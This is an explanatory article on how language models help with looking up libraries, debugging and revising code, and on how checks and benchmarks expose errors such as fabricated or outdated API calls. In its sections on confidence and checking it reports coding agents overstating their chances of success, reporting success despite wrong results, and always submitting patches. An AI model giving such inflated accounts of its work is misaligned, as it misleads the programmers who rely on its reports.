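# Language models as aids to software development: looking things up, debugging, revising code, and the errors they introduce

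## How a language model produces code, and how code is checked

A language model is a computer program that continues text, including the source code of software. Programmers ask such models how to use existing software, why a program fails, and how to change earlier code. Some tools built on these models propose the next few lines at the cursor, some answer questions in a conversation, and coding agents read files, edit them and run commands without a prompt at each step. All of these tools produce code by the same method, and most of the checks programmers use on that code are much older than language models.

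### Libraries, APIs and versions

Most programs build on existing code. To draw a chart or multiply two grids of numbers, a programmer usually takes the code from a library, a collection of ready-made functions that other people maintain. A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs, called parameters, and returns a result. The functions and parameters through which a program uses a library make up the library's API (application programming interface).

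Code that uses an API must get its names exactly right. For example, the function `numpy.histogram` in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, counts how many values fall into each of a series of ranges. The call `numpy.histogram(ages, bins=10)` counts the ages in each of ten ranges, but `numpy.histogram(ages, boxes=10)` fails because the function has no parameter named `boxes`.

A library's API changes from version to version. SciPy, for example, used to offer NumPy's `histogram` function as `scipy.histogram`, until its maintainers removed it and pointed users to NumPy's. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (*When LLMs Lag Behind*, 2026) gathered 270 API changes from recent releases of eight Python libraries: 45 removals or planned removals, 128 modifications and 97 additions. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (*LibEvoBench*, 2026) traced the public functions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy through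 29 versions and found that between 33 and 71 percent of them, depending on the library, had appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters.

Old versions also stay in use for years. Many projects fix the exact version of each library they depend on so that an update cannot break anything unexpectedly. Cipollone and colleagues examined some 70,000 public dependency lists and found that a large share trailed the latest release. Whether a call is correct therefore depends on the version the project has installed. An anachronistic call is one that is right for another version but wrong for the installed one.

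### One token at a time

A language model builds a program out of tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, rather than retrieving a finished program from a store. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the specification page for one of its models, puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 words, so a word averages a little under two tokens.

A language model writes code one token at a time. It takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the chosen token is one that marks the end. A program of two hundred lines takes a couple of thousand rounds. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, and they generate it in the same way.

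The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers set by training. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it public code, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. In Python files, `import numpy as` is nearly always followed by `np`, so the model learns to predict `np` there. It learns brackets, indentation and common idioms in the same way.

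Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out what errors this stage should leave behind. They start from a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them plausible falsehoods drawn at random, and separate the two. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove a lower bound on how often the model produces falsehoods of its own:

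err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model produces falsehoods, err_sort is its error rate on the sorting task, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. δ is normally small after this stage. When there are far more erroneous statements than valid ones, the last two terms are nearly zero, so the model's rate of falsehoods is at least about twice its sorting error rate.

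The bound matters when facts have no pattern. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules, which make correct spellings easy to tell from errors. Birthdays follow no such rules, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has just finished this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Code contains both regular patterns and arbitrary facts. Every opening bracket needs a closing one, and the training text contains millions of examples of that rule. The name of a parameter in an obscure function, such as `bins` or `boxes`, is an arbitrary choice, like a birthday, and may appear in the training text only a handful of times. The theorem concerns plausible statements in general, so applying it to code is an analogy, but it fits the common experience that models write tidy code with a wrong name in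 it.

### Recalled knowledge and supplied context

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing was added to its training data. Developers publish these dates but don't always mean the same thing by them. Anthropic gives a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". That date is June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, and February 2025 for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page shows a longer lag between cutoff and release, from January to June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026. A function added to a library in August 2026 is not in the training data of any of these models.

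Users do not always take a model's training cutoff into account. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes six conversations in which people asked for code that used the latest version of a library, as if the model kept up with releases. In three of them, the model mentioned its cutoff and then made suggestions anyway. In another, the user eventually identified the problem as an outdated version and pasted in a link to the library's official documentation.

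That user was moving from one source of information to another. Recalled knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone; researchers also call it parametric knowledge. Supplied context is the text the model receives at the time of use, such as the question, the project's files, an error message, or a page of documentation. Conversations don't change the weights, so a programmer's correction is missing from later conversations unless someone, or some part of the tool, supplies it again. The context also has a maximum size, which is a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1. Retrieval means finding relevant documents and adding them to the context before the model answers.

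Supplying context can make a model's code much more accurate. Cipollone and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Qwen code with one library call missing. Adding a description of the missing function, with its name blanked out, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stating the library's version had no measurable effect. A version number only helps a model that has already learned what changed in that version, and apparently these models mostly had not.

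A model can also fall back on what it recalls even when the prompt contains newer information. Ashik and colleagues asked eleven models for short examples that used recently changed functions. When the prompt held only a brief note on the change, 43 percent of the examples that adopted the change ran. With the full documentation, 66 percent did. Some examples failed because they called the old API, even though the prompt spelled out its replacement. The models were older and mostly small, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, and the size of the effect probably does not carry over to the models of late 2026.

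A coding agent can fetch context by opening the documentation or inspecting the installed library. But Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent does this only when something indicates that it is missing information. If the model recalls a plausible call that happens to work in some fashion, nothing triggers the search.

### Why a fluent answer is no sign of a right one

Readers take hesitation, vagueness and clumsy wording as signs that a writer is unsure. These signs are mostly missing from model output, because the same loop produces right and wrong tokens, and both fit equally well into the surrounding sentence or line. For example, the incorrect argument `boxes=10` looks as neat as the correct `bins=10`.

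The model assigns a probability to each token, which gives something like a measure of its confidence. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) treats these probabilities as a usable signal, but one that can be too high or too low until someone rescales it against code whose correctness is known. A programmer reading the answer normally sees only the text, without the probabilities.

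Asking a model how sure it is gives only limited help, because models tend to overstate their confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reviews the results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, where every model in the original study stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found the same problem in coding agents. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35 percent of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27 percent and Gemini 3 Pro on 22 percent, and all three overestimated their chances of success both before starting and after finishing. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so these success rates are out of date, and the study doesn't show whether newer models are less overconfident.

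Kalai and colleagues blame part of this on grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who tune models to do well on such benchmarks are in effect training them to guess.

Neither the fact that a model gives an answer nor its confident tone is a reliable sign that the answer is correct. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran GPT-5 250 times on bug reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real open-source projects. GPT-5 submitted a patch (a set of changes to the code) every time, and 44 percent of the patches passed the projects' tests. Gemini submitted a patch in only 70 percent of runs but fixed more of the bugs.

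### Five levels of checking

The text of the code does not show whether it is correct, so programmers have to check it by other means. These checks come in levels, each stricter than the last.

| Level | What is true of the code | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It parses: the text obeys the grammar of the programming language | A compiler |
| 2 | Its names and types resolve: everything it refers to exists, and each value is of a kind that the operation accepts | A compiler, or a separate type checker |
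| 3 | It runs without an error | Running it, which a test suite does |
| 4 | It passes the tests at hand | A test suite |
| 5 | It does what the person who wanted it intended | A human reviewer, though not infallibly |

The Python line `print(10 / 2)` divides ten by two and displays the result. Small changes break it at each of the first three levels:

```
print(10 / 2      level 1: a bracket is missing
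prnt(10 / 2)      level 2: no function has this name
print(10 / 0)     level 3: nothing can divide by zero
```

Python raises a SyntaxError for the first line, a NameError for the second and a ZeroDivisionError for the third. The third line is grammatical, all its names exist, and zero is a valid number, so the error appears only when Python tries to divide. A successful run is therefore evidence only about the inputs it used. A line that divides ten by whatever number the user types in will work until someone types zero.

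A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run, and in languages such as C, Java and Rust it rejects code that fails at level 1 or 2. Such checks, which do not run the code, are called static checks. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) describes a typical level 2 failure by GPT-4.1-mini, which used a standard number type in C++ but left out the line that makes the type available. Omissions like that accounted for 56.6 percent of the compilation errors in the study's C++ code. Python does less checking before code runs. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* explains that Python detects undefined names during execution, so a misspelt function name can go unnoticed in a line that rarely runs, unless the programmer uses a separate type checker.

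A model can also use a compiler's messages, because they usually name the faulty line. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) compared models that wrote code in one go with the same models with access to a compiler. With access, syntax errors (level 1) fell by 75 percent, and references to things that do not exist (level 2) fell by 87 percent. A compiler does not detect errors at the higher levels.

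A test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer that somebody wrote down beforehand. A test suite, which is a collection of tests, defines level 4 and also exposes failures at the first three levels, at least in the lines it reaches. How strongly a pass suggests that the code is correct depends on the tests and on who wrote them. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in stages, the agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8 percent of stages. Only 52.7 percent of those stages also passed the benchmark's hidden tests, hardly more than the 50.4 percent of all stages that did. Of the stages where the agents' own tests failed, 45.2 percent still passed the hidden ones. In this setting, a pass on an agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the code was correct, and a failure was only slightly better evidence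 that it was wrong.

There are no automatic signals at level 5. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) set an agent to work in a company's business software, where a wrong field name raised an error immediately but a wrong business decision usually raised none. The agent almost always reported success. Subtly wrong code passes static checks and runs without an error but does not do what was intended. Finding it takes a person, or something else, that understands its purpose.

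Many organisations therefore have a colleague read each change before it is merged. At Google, a reviewer's approval includes a check for "correctness and comprehension". Unlike a compiler, a reviewer can ask what the change is for and notice that the tests check the wrong thing. People are poor at spotting a missing bracket in hundreds of lines of code, so it makes sense to leave the lower levels of checking to machines and have the reviewer concentrate on the last one.

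## Line completion, conversation and agents

Programmers use language models through completion tools, which propose code at the cursor; chat assistants, which answer messages in a browser or inside the code editor; and coding agents, which run commands and act on the results. The three differ in the text the model receives, what it returns, and when the programmer can check the result.

| Kind of tool | What the model receives | What it returns | When the programmer can check |
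|---|---|---|---|
| Completion tool | The code around the cursor | A few characters or lines | Before each suggestion enters the file |
| Chat assistant | The conversation so far, plus pasted text or project files | An answer, a piece of code or a proposed edit | After each reply |
| Coding agent | A task, then the files it opens and the output of the commands it runs | A set of changes, often across several files | When it finishes, or when it stops to ask permission |

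### Completion

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that works out the average age of a club's members, and the cursor is on the empty second line:

```
def mean_age(people):
    
print(round(mean_age(members), 1))
```

A completion tool might show `return sum(p.age for p in people) / len(people)` in grey at that spot. The programmer can press a key to accept the line or type anything else to dismiss it.

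The last line, after the cursor, rounds the result of `mean_age`, so the function has to return a number, not print one. A model that only continues text from left to right could not use that clue. Developers therefore train models on code files cut into a beginning, a middle and an end, with the middle moved to the back and special markers between the pieces. The model learns to write the middle given the beginning and the end. When a programmer pauses, the tool sends the text before the cursor, then the text after it, and the model writes what belongs in between.

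A line-completion suggestion must arrive within a fraction of a second, or the programmer will usually have typed something that makes it useless. Completion tools therefore tend to use small, fast models and short outputs, and they have no time to reason at length or run the code. The first release of GitHub Copilot, in 2021, offered only completion, as Tang, Chen and colleagues recount in *Programming by Chat* (2026). It worked on a short stretch of code in one file and could not run anything or coordinate edits across files.

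The programmer checks a completion by reading a line or two while the problem is still fresh. This is the earliest check that any of the three kinds allows, but it is often hasty. The line suggested above is correct for any club with members, but it divides by zero and fails when the list is empty, which is easy to miss in a one-second glance.

Researchers studied these tools closely when they only completed code. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2023), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers work with Copilot and found two ways of using it. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write next and uses the tool to write it faster. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses the tool to see the options. A long suggestion interrupts someone who is accelerating, but someone who is exploring may want several long ones to compare.

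In *Reading Between the Lines* (2024), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had 21 programmers complete tasks with Copilot and then label, from a recording, what they had been doing at each moment. The programmers spent more than a fifth of the session checking suggestions, so Copilot has to save more typing time than that to make them faster overall. Both studies observed small groups using early versions of Copilot, so the percentage is out of date. The distinction between acceleration and exploration is still useful, because it depends on what the programmer knows, not on the model.

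### Conversation

A chat assistant waits for a message and has more time to answer it. Each time the programmer writes something, the tool sends the model the whole exchange so far, because the model itself keeps no record of earlier messages. One developer in *Programming by Chat* could therefore write "Nope, still gray." and expect a sensible reply. The earlier messages said what should have changed colour.

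A conversation grows with every reply, and long error logs or files make it grow quickly. If it reaches the model's maximum context size, the tool has to drop or summarise part of it. Well before then, it may contain abandoned ideas and outdated versions of the code. Starting a new conversation removes these, but also removes anything useful the programmer had explained.

Where the conversation takes place determines how much of the project the model receives. A chatbot in a browser starts with only what the programmer types or pastes. If the programmer pastes `mean_age` and asks why it crashes, the model can point out the empty list, but it cannot identify the other functions that call `mean_age` and would have to handle a changed result. An assistant inside the editor can search the project for those functions and propose edits to several files.

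Chat also suits a wider range of requests. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, searched open-source projects in January 2025 for places where developers said they had used ChatGPT or Copilot, and sorted 624 of them by hand. ChatGPT's uses fell into 61 categories, including learning and working with data, and Copilot's fell into 39, most of them tied to the editor or other development tools. The counts cover only uses that developers chose to disclose, and Copilot had already gained a chat function, so this is only a loose comparison between a general chatbot and a tool built into the editor.

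### Agents

An agent extends the mechanism used in conversation, but the next message usually comes from the computer instead of a person. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there.

Suppose the programmer tells an agent that the monthly report crashes for clubs with no members. The agent might go through these steps:

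1. It searches the project for the report, runs it for an empty club and gets a ZeroDivisionError from `mean_age`.
2. It edits `mean_age` to return Python's empty value, `None`, when the list is empty, and runs the report again.
3. The report now fails one line later, because `round` cannot round `None`.
4. It edits that line to print "no members", and a third run ends without an error.

The programmer sent one message, and the agent made two edits and ran the report three times. A chat assistant that could not run code would probably have stopped after the first edit, leaving the programmer to find the second error.

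The loop lets an agent apply the first four levels of checking before anyone looks at the code. It also delays human review, so the programmer has more code to read at once, including decisions that nobody asked about, such as whether the report should list an empty club as "no members" or leave it out. A successful run cannot show which choice is right, and the *FeatureArc* results suggest that the agent's own tests may not help much either.

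Most people oversee agents while they work. Many agents can stop and ask before they run a command or change something outside the project. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late April survey of 1,100 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Sixty percent blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. About two thirds used a single agent rather than several at once.

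### Products on the boundary

Some editors predict the next edit instead of the next line. They do not fit the definitions neatly, but they belong with the completion tools because their suggestions are short, arrive unasked, and enter the file only when the programmer accepts them. If the programmer renames `people` to `adults` in the first line of `mean_age`, for example, the tool highlights the old name further down and offers to change it too. One keypress moves the cursor there and another accepts the change. Checking the suggestion takes a little more care than checking added code, because the programmer has to compare the new code with the code it replaces.

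The chat panel in an editor such as Cursor is harder to classify because it can work as either a chat assistant or an agent. Sometimes it proposes an edit and waits. At other times it runs the tests, reads the failure and edits again before replying. As a practical rule, the tool is working as an agent if it acts on the results of its own actions between two human messages, whatever the panel is called.

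Some browser chatbots can also run code and repeatedly correct their own syntax errors, but they do this on a separate computer that does not contain the project. The programmer still has to copy the code into the project, where a call that worked on the chatbot's computer may fail because a different version of a library is installed. For the programmer's purposes, such a chatbot is therefore still a chat assistant.

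Models also have uses outside the three kinds, such as describing code changes without writing any code. Tufano and colleagues found 21,933 pull requests (proposed changes that others review before adding them to a project) whose descriptions Copilot had written. A wrong description can mislead the reviewer.

### What developers write to an assistant

Surveys can show that people use these tools, but not what they type into them. Tang and colleagues collected 74,998 chat messages from 1,300 public projects. The messages came from 11,579 sessions that 899 developers had with Cursor or GitHub Copilot inside their editors.

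The researchers found the chats through SpecStory, an add-on that saves conversations as text files in the project's folder. When a developer publishes the folder on GitHub, the conversations are published too. On March 4, 2026, the researchers searched GitHub for these files, which covered sessions from September 2024 onward. They removed 3,512 duplicates, more than half of them one developer's backups, and kept only the messages written by people.

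Three researchers then devised a scheme of 20 kinds of message in seven groups. They could not reuse Mozannar and colleagues' labels, which suit single suggestions better than long exchanges. GPT-5 mini applied the new scheme to every message. To test its labels, two researchers labelled 400 messages by hand. Averaged over the 20 kinds, 77 percent of the model's labels matched theirs, and it found 85 percent of the labels they had assigned. The researchers did not always agree with each other either, so the results are less precise than their decimals suggest.

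| What the message does | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| **Asks for code** | **34.53%** |
| Changes existing or unfinished code (iterative modification) | 24.84% |
| Corrects code that runs but misses the intent | 7.21% |
| Asks for something new (new implementation) | 5.86% |
| **Reports a failure** | **24.00%** |
| Describes the symptom | 14.77% |
| Pastes an error log | 8.84% |
| Reports that an earlier fix did not work | 3.76% |
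| **Asks a question** | **19.17%** |
| About the existing project | 8.19% |
| About plans or design | 7.81% |
| About general knowledge | 3.56% |
| **Asks for other work, such as running commands or writing documents** | **16.48%** |
| **Supplies information or sets rules** | **14.08%** |
| **Steers the session, for example with "continue"** | **11.47%** |
| **Asks for a check of code or results (validation)** | **3.99%** |

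The shares add up to more than 100 percent because about 30 percent of messages do more than one thing.

Requests to change code outnumber requests for new code by about four to one, partly because one request for a new feature can lead to a dozen corrections. New implementation accounted for 15.89 percent of opening messages but only 4.03 percent of later ones. Fifty-eight percent of sessions had three messages or fewer, and the longest had 156. Sessions with at least four messages account for roughly six in every seven messages. The table therefore describes the typical message better than the typical session, and it does not measure how much code each message produced.

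Developers seldom included a diagnosis when they reported a failure. They pasted the log, described what they saw on the screen, or wrote little more than "still stuck", and left the assistant to find the cause. Similarly, when they asked about existing code, they more often asked how the system behaved than what a particular line did.

The 7.21 percent of messages that correct working code concern the fifth level of checking. This figure includes only the cases that somebody noticed, so it doesn't measure how many others were missed.

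The 3.99 percent for validation covers only requests to the assistant, so it does not measure how many developers check the code. A developer who reads the changes or tries out the program leaves no trace in the logs, and SpecStory does not reliably record whether someone accepted or rejected an edit. Tang and colleagues also raise the concern that if the same assistant diagnoses the fault, explains the code and judges the fix, no independent check remains to catch its mistakes.

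Developers also worked around the limits of the context window. When they started a new session, they tended to continue the same kind of work, which suggests that they wanted a fresh context rather than a new task. In 6.85 percent of messages they asked for documents, often plans or progress notes that the next session could start from.

#### Six types of session

Tang and colleagues also looked for patterns in the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages. They reduced each session to its sequence of labels and measured the distance between any two sequences:

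d(s, s′) = cost of turning s into s′ / length of the longer sequence

Inserting or deleting a message counts as 1, as does replacing a label with one from a different group. Replacing a label with one from the same group counts as 0.5. If two three-message sessions differ only in the second message, where one developer described a symptom and the other pasted a log, the distance is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17, because both labels belong to failure reports. Two three-message sessions whose labels have no groups in common would be at distance 1. A clustering algorithm then gathered the sessions around six representative ones.

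| Type of session | Share of the 4,864 | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Focused iterative refinement | 23.81% | 61% of messages ask for code, mostly changes |
| Failure-driven debugging | 19.90% | 53% of messages report failures |
| Extended iterative co-development | 18.42% | A median of 27 messages, mixing all kinds of work |
| Planning and comprehension | 15.77% | Half of the messages ask questions |
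| Toolchain-oriented operations | 12.64% | 55% of messages ask for commands, documents and similar work |
| Continuation-driven delegation | 9.46% | 31% of messages just tell the assistant to go on |

Debugging sessions showed the clearest trend. They typically began with a request to change something, the change broke something else, and the developer spent the rest of the session on repairs. The share of messages reporting failures rose from 44 percent at the start to 60 percent at the end. In continuation-driven sessions, the developer set out the task and the rules at the beginning and then mostly wrote "continue", which made these conversations close to using an agent.

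The types are not clearly separated. The researchers tried every number of groups from 2 to 20 and chose six because it scored best on a standard measure of separation. Its score was only 0.07, where 1 means cleanly separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones. They therefore treat the six as typical patterns, not natural classes.

#### Whose conversations these are

In the sample, 67.3 percent of projects had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 recorded changes over four active days. Few came from company teams with shared code and mandatory review. Everyone in the sample had installed SpecStory and published their chats, so they were probably keener on these tools than most. They may also have chosen to publish sessions they were proud of. The researchers think this selection matters less than it might, because the add-on exports chats in bulk and the logs contain many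 unresolved failures.

The researchers also left out 1,705 sessions with command-line agents, mainly Claude Code, because those logs mix human messages with tool output and people use such agents differently. The results therefore describe conversation in the editor, not work with agents in general. The data include requests for fixes but no information on whether the fixes were any good.

### How many developers use each kind

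The omission of command-line agents matters more and more because agents have spread quickly. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 59 percent of respondents used agents at work, up from 31 percent in its 2025 survey, and daily use rose from 14 to 37 percent. Another 16 percent, down from 37 percent, used only AI tools that do not act on their own, such as completion and chat. But the share who used no AI also rose, from 14 to 21 percent. Few developers probably gave up AI in that year, so the two surveys probably reached different people. If so, part of the change in agent use may also come from the difference in samples.

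Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports on the larger annual survey, which had more than 30,000 respondents. Among those who used AI, 66 percent used coding agents and 63 percent used chatbots, which means many used both. Of those who used coding assistants or agents, 73 percent did so every day. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot were the most popular agents, at 66 and 59 percent.

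JetBrains, which sells programming tools including coding agents, reports higher figures. JetBrains (2026) found that 90 percent of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January 2026, and that 74 percent had adopted tools made for developers, not only general chatbots. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reported that between May and July, 90 percent of professional developers used agents at work at least once a week and 68 percent used them daily. More than 15,000 professionals answered that survey, and JetBrains weighted the answers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products. JetBrains has an interest in the success of agents, but the gap between its 90 percent for agents and Stack Overflow's 59 percent may also have other causes. Stack Overflow's April respondents included students, researchers and executives, and they answered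 at least a week earlier, when use was growing fast.

JetBrains also found that the share of professional developers using Claude Code rose from 18 percent in January to 39 percent by the summer, while the share using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3 to 16 percent. GitHub Copilot's share fell from 29 to 21 percent over a year. These figures are lower than Stack Overflow's partly because they are based on all professional developers, not just those who use agents.

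These product shares do not measure how many people use completion tools. Copilot now offers completion, chat and an agent under one name, so a person who reports using it may use any of them. Completion is probably still widespread as an editor feature.

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers using AI tools at 44 percent in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. The 2026 survey results are not directly comparable with these figures. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the question changed from whether people use AI in their "development process" to which kinds of AI tool or agent they use in their role at work. The survey also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. In every year, Stack Overflow recruited volunteers, mainly through its own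 website, blog and email list.

In the annual survey, the most common uses of AI were generating code in areas respondents already know (67 percent) and debugging (61 percent), while only 20 percent used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. To find answers, 83 percent still searched online and 70 percent asked an AI agent. In an earlier survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that only 1 percent of respondents relied on AI alone, while 58 percent used it with technical documentation.

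## Looking up how a library works

A library's manual lists functions by name, so it helps most when the programmer already knows the name. A language model can suggest a function from the programmer's description of the job. The suggestion's reliability depends mainly on how common the function is, whether it has changed between versions, and whether the model has the documentation in its context.

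### What a model offers in place of a manual

A programmer who has never heard the word "histogram" can ask a chat assistant how to count a club's members in each ten-year age group, and the model will very probably propose `numpy.histogram`. Manuals, tutorials and forum answers in the training data pair descriptions like this with that name, which makes the name a likely continuation.

A manual illustrates the function on made-up numbers. The assistant can write the call for the programmer's own code:

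```
ages = [p.age for p in members]
counts, edges = numpy.histogram(ages, bins=range(0, 101, 10))
```

Here `range(0, 101, 10)` gives the boundaries 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the function returns the count for each group along with the boundaries. A completion tool can suggest nearly the same lines if the programmer types a comment such as "count members by age group".

The programmer can also ask about details, such as which group includes a member who is exactly 20 (the one that starts at 20) or what happens to a member aged 101 (`numpy.histogram` leaves that person out without a warning). A manual may contain such details too, but the reader has to know that they matter. Unless someone supplies the documentation, however, the model's follow-up answers come from the same recalled knowledge as its first one, so asking "are you sure?" is not a substitute for checking the manual.

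### Four outcomes

Any function that a model proposes falls into one of four groups. Cipollone and colleagues assign the group automatically, by looking up each name in a record of which functions existed in which version of the library. For the club's age groups, in a project with recent versions of NumPy and SciPy, the four could look like this:

| Outcome | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
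| Correct | `numpy.histogram(ages, bins=10)` | Returns the counts |
| Real but not the one intended | `numpy.histogram_bin_edges(ages, bins=10)` | Returns the boundaries of the groups without the counts |
| Anachronistic | `scipy.histogram(ages, bins=10)` | Fails, though it worked in older versions of SciPy |
| Fabricated | `numpy.count_ranges(ages, 10)` | Fails, because NumPy has never had this function |

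Models can also use parameters that are made up or belong to a different version of the library. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked GPT-4o mini for a violin plot, a kind of chart, in version 0.13.0 of the Python library seaborn. The model set the smoothness of the outline with `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

Invented function names and names from the wrong version of a library normally cause an error as soon as the line runs. (An invented package name is more dangerous, because an attacker can register it.) A call to a real function may run without an error even if the function does the wrong job or its behavior has changed between versions. For example, `RandomForestClassifier()`, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, creates a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. If the programmer doesn't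 specify the number of trees, the default is 10 before version 0.22 and 100 from then on. The line runs in both cases, but the predictions can differ, and checking that the name exists won't reveal the problem.

### Common functions and rare ones

Models recall widely used functions best, because the training data contains more examples of them. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. They counted how often each of several hundred functions for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code for training models. They then wrote 622 short Python programs that stopped just before a call to one of these functions, with a comment describing what the call should do. They judged a model's answer valid if it called the right function with arguments that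 the function accepts.

| Appearances in the training collection | GPT-4o | StarCoder2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 94% | 84% |
| 11 to 100 | 79% | 37% |
| 10 or fewer | 39% | 12% |

StarCoder2-3B is a small model trained on this collection. For GPT-4o the counts are only a stand-in for its training data, which OpenAI does not publish. Both models are now old, and current ones would surely do better on every row. The slope is likely to remain, because a parameter name is an arbitrary fact that a model can learn only from examples, though large models seem to need fewer examples.

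The stability of a function's interface matters for a related reason. If the interface has never changed, every example in the training data shows the same way to call the function, whichever version the programmer had installed. If it has changed, the examples conflict, and few state the version.

### When the function has changed

Misra and colleagues tested this conflict with 328 Python problems, each built around a documented change in one of 26 libraries. The versions dated from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen code for them in training. Each prompt named the version, and the tests ran with that version installed. The best models of early 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48 to 51 percent of the problems. They did worst on features that were new in the named version.

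In June 2026, Cipollone and colleagues published a much larger test with newer models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To get reliable answers, they installed each of the 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy and compared its contents with the official documentation. A function counted as present only if both sources agreed. From this record and from public code they made about 125,000 questions of three kinds:

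- Complete a piece of code from a real project in which one library call is missing.
- Name a function, given the part of the library it belongs to and a description with the name blanked out.
- List all the parameters of a named function in a given version.

The models had no tools and no time to reason before answering. All of them did better on stable functions, which were identical in every version, than on functions that had appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters:

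| Model | Stable functions | Changing functions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

GPT-4.1 had a gap of 12.6 points, so about a year of progress halved the difference without closing it.

To rank the models, Cipollone and colleagues combined the two averages and subtracted two penalties:

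score = 2SE / (S + E) − ½ · spread − ½ · anachronisms

S is the score on stable functions and E the score on changing ones. The first term is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower score, so excellent results on stable functions can't make up for poor results on changing ones. The spread is the standard deviation of E across versions, and the last term is the rate of anachronistic answers. For GPT-5.4, the harmonic mean is 89.1 and the penalties are 2.0 and 1.0, which leaves about 86. GPT-5.5 has the same harmonic mean but came second with 85.1 because its results varied more between versions.

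#### A later cutoff is not enough

The gap was smallest for the oldest releases and grew toward the newest. Knowledge cutoffs explain only part of this pattern. The gap also widened for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, whose cutoffs are later than every version in the test. For models with cutoffs in the middle of the period, accuracy on changing functions fell by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

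Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code programmers had written for each version by the time of training. Three months after a release, most of the available examples are still written for its predecessors. If they are right, models with later cutoffs, such as GPT-6 Astra, will handle the releases in this test better but have the same trouble with newer ones.

The researchers also repeated the PyTorch questions with reasoning switched on for three models. Scores rose more for changing functions than for stable ones, but the gap between the two still widened toward recent releases. For GPT-5.1, it grew from 5.2 points at the oldest release to 21.7 at the newest, compared with 7.5 and 24.8 without reasoning. Naming the version in the prompt, which had made almost no difference without reasoning, raised accuracy on changing functions by 1.7 to 2.8 points.

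#### Which mistakes the models make

The mix of mistakes depends on the strength of the model. These are the results for naming PyTorch functions that had changed:

| Model | Correct | Real but not intended | Anachronistic | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 31.9% | 14.4% | 0.8% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 9.9% | 0.5% | 9.7% |
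| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 6.7% |

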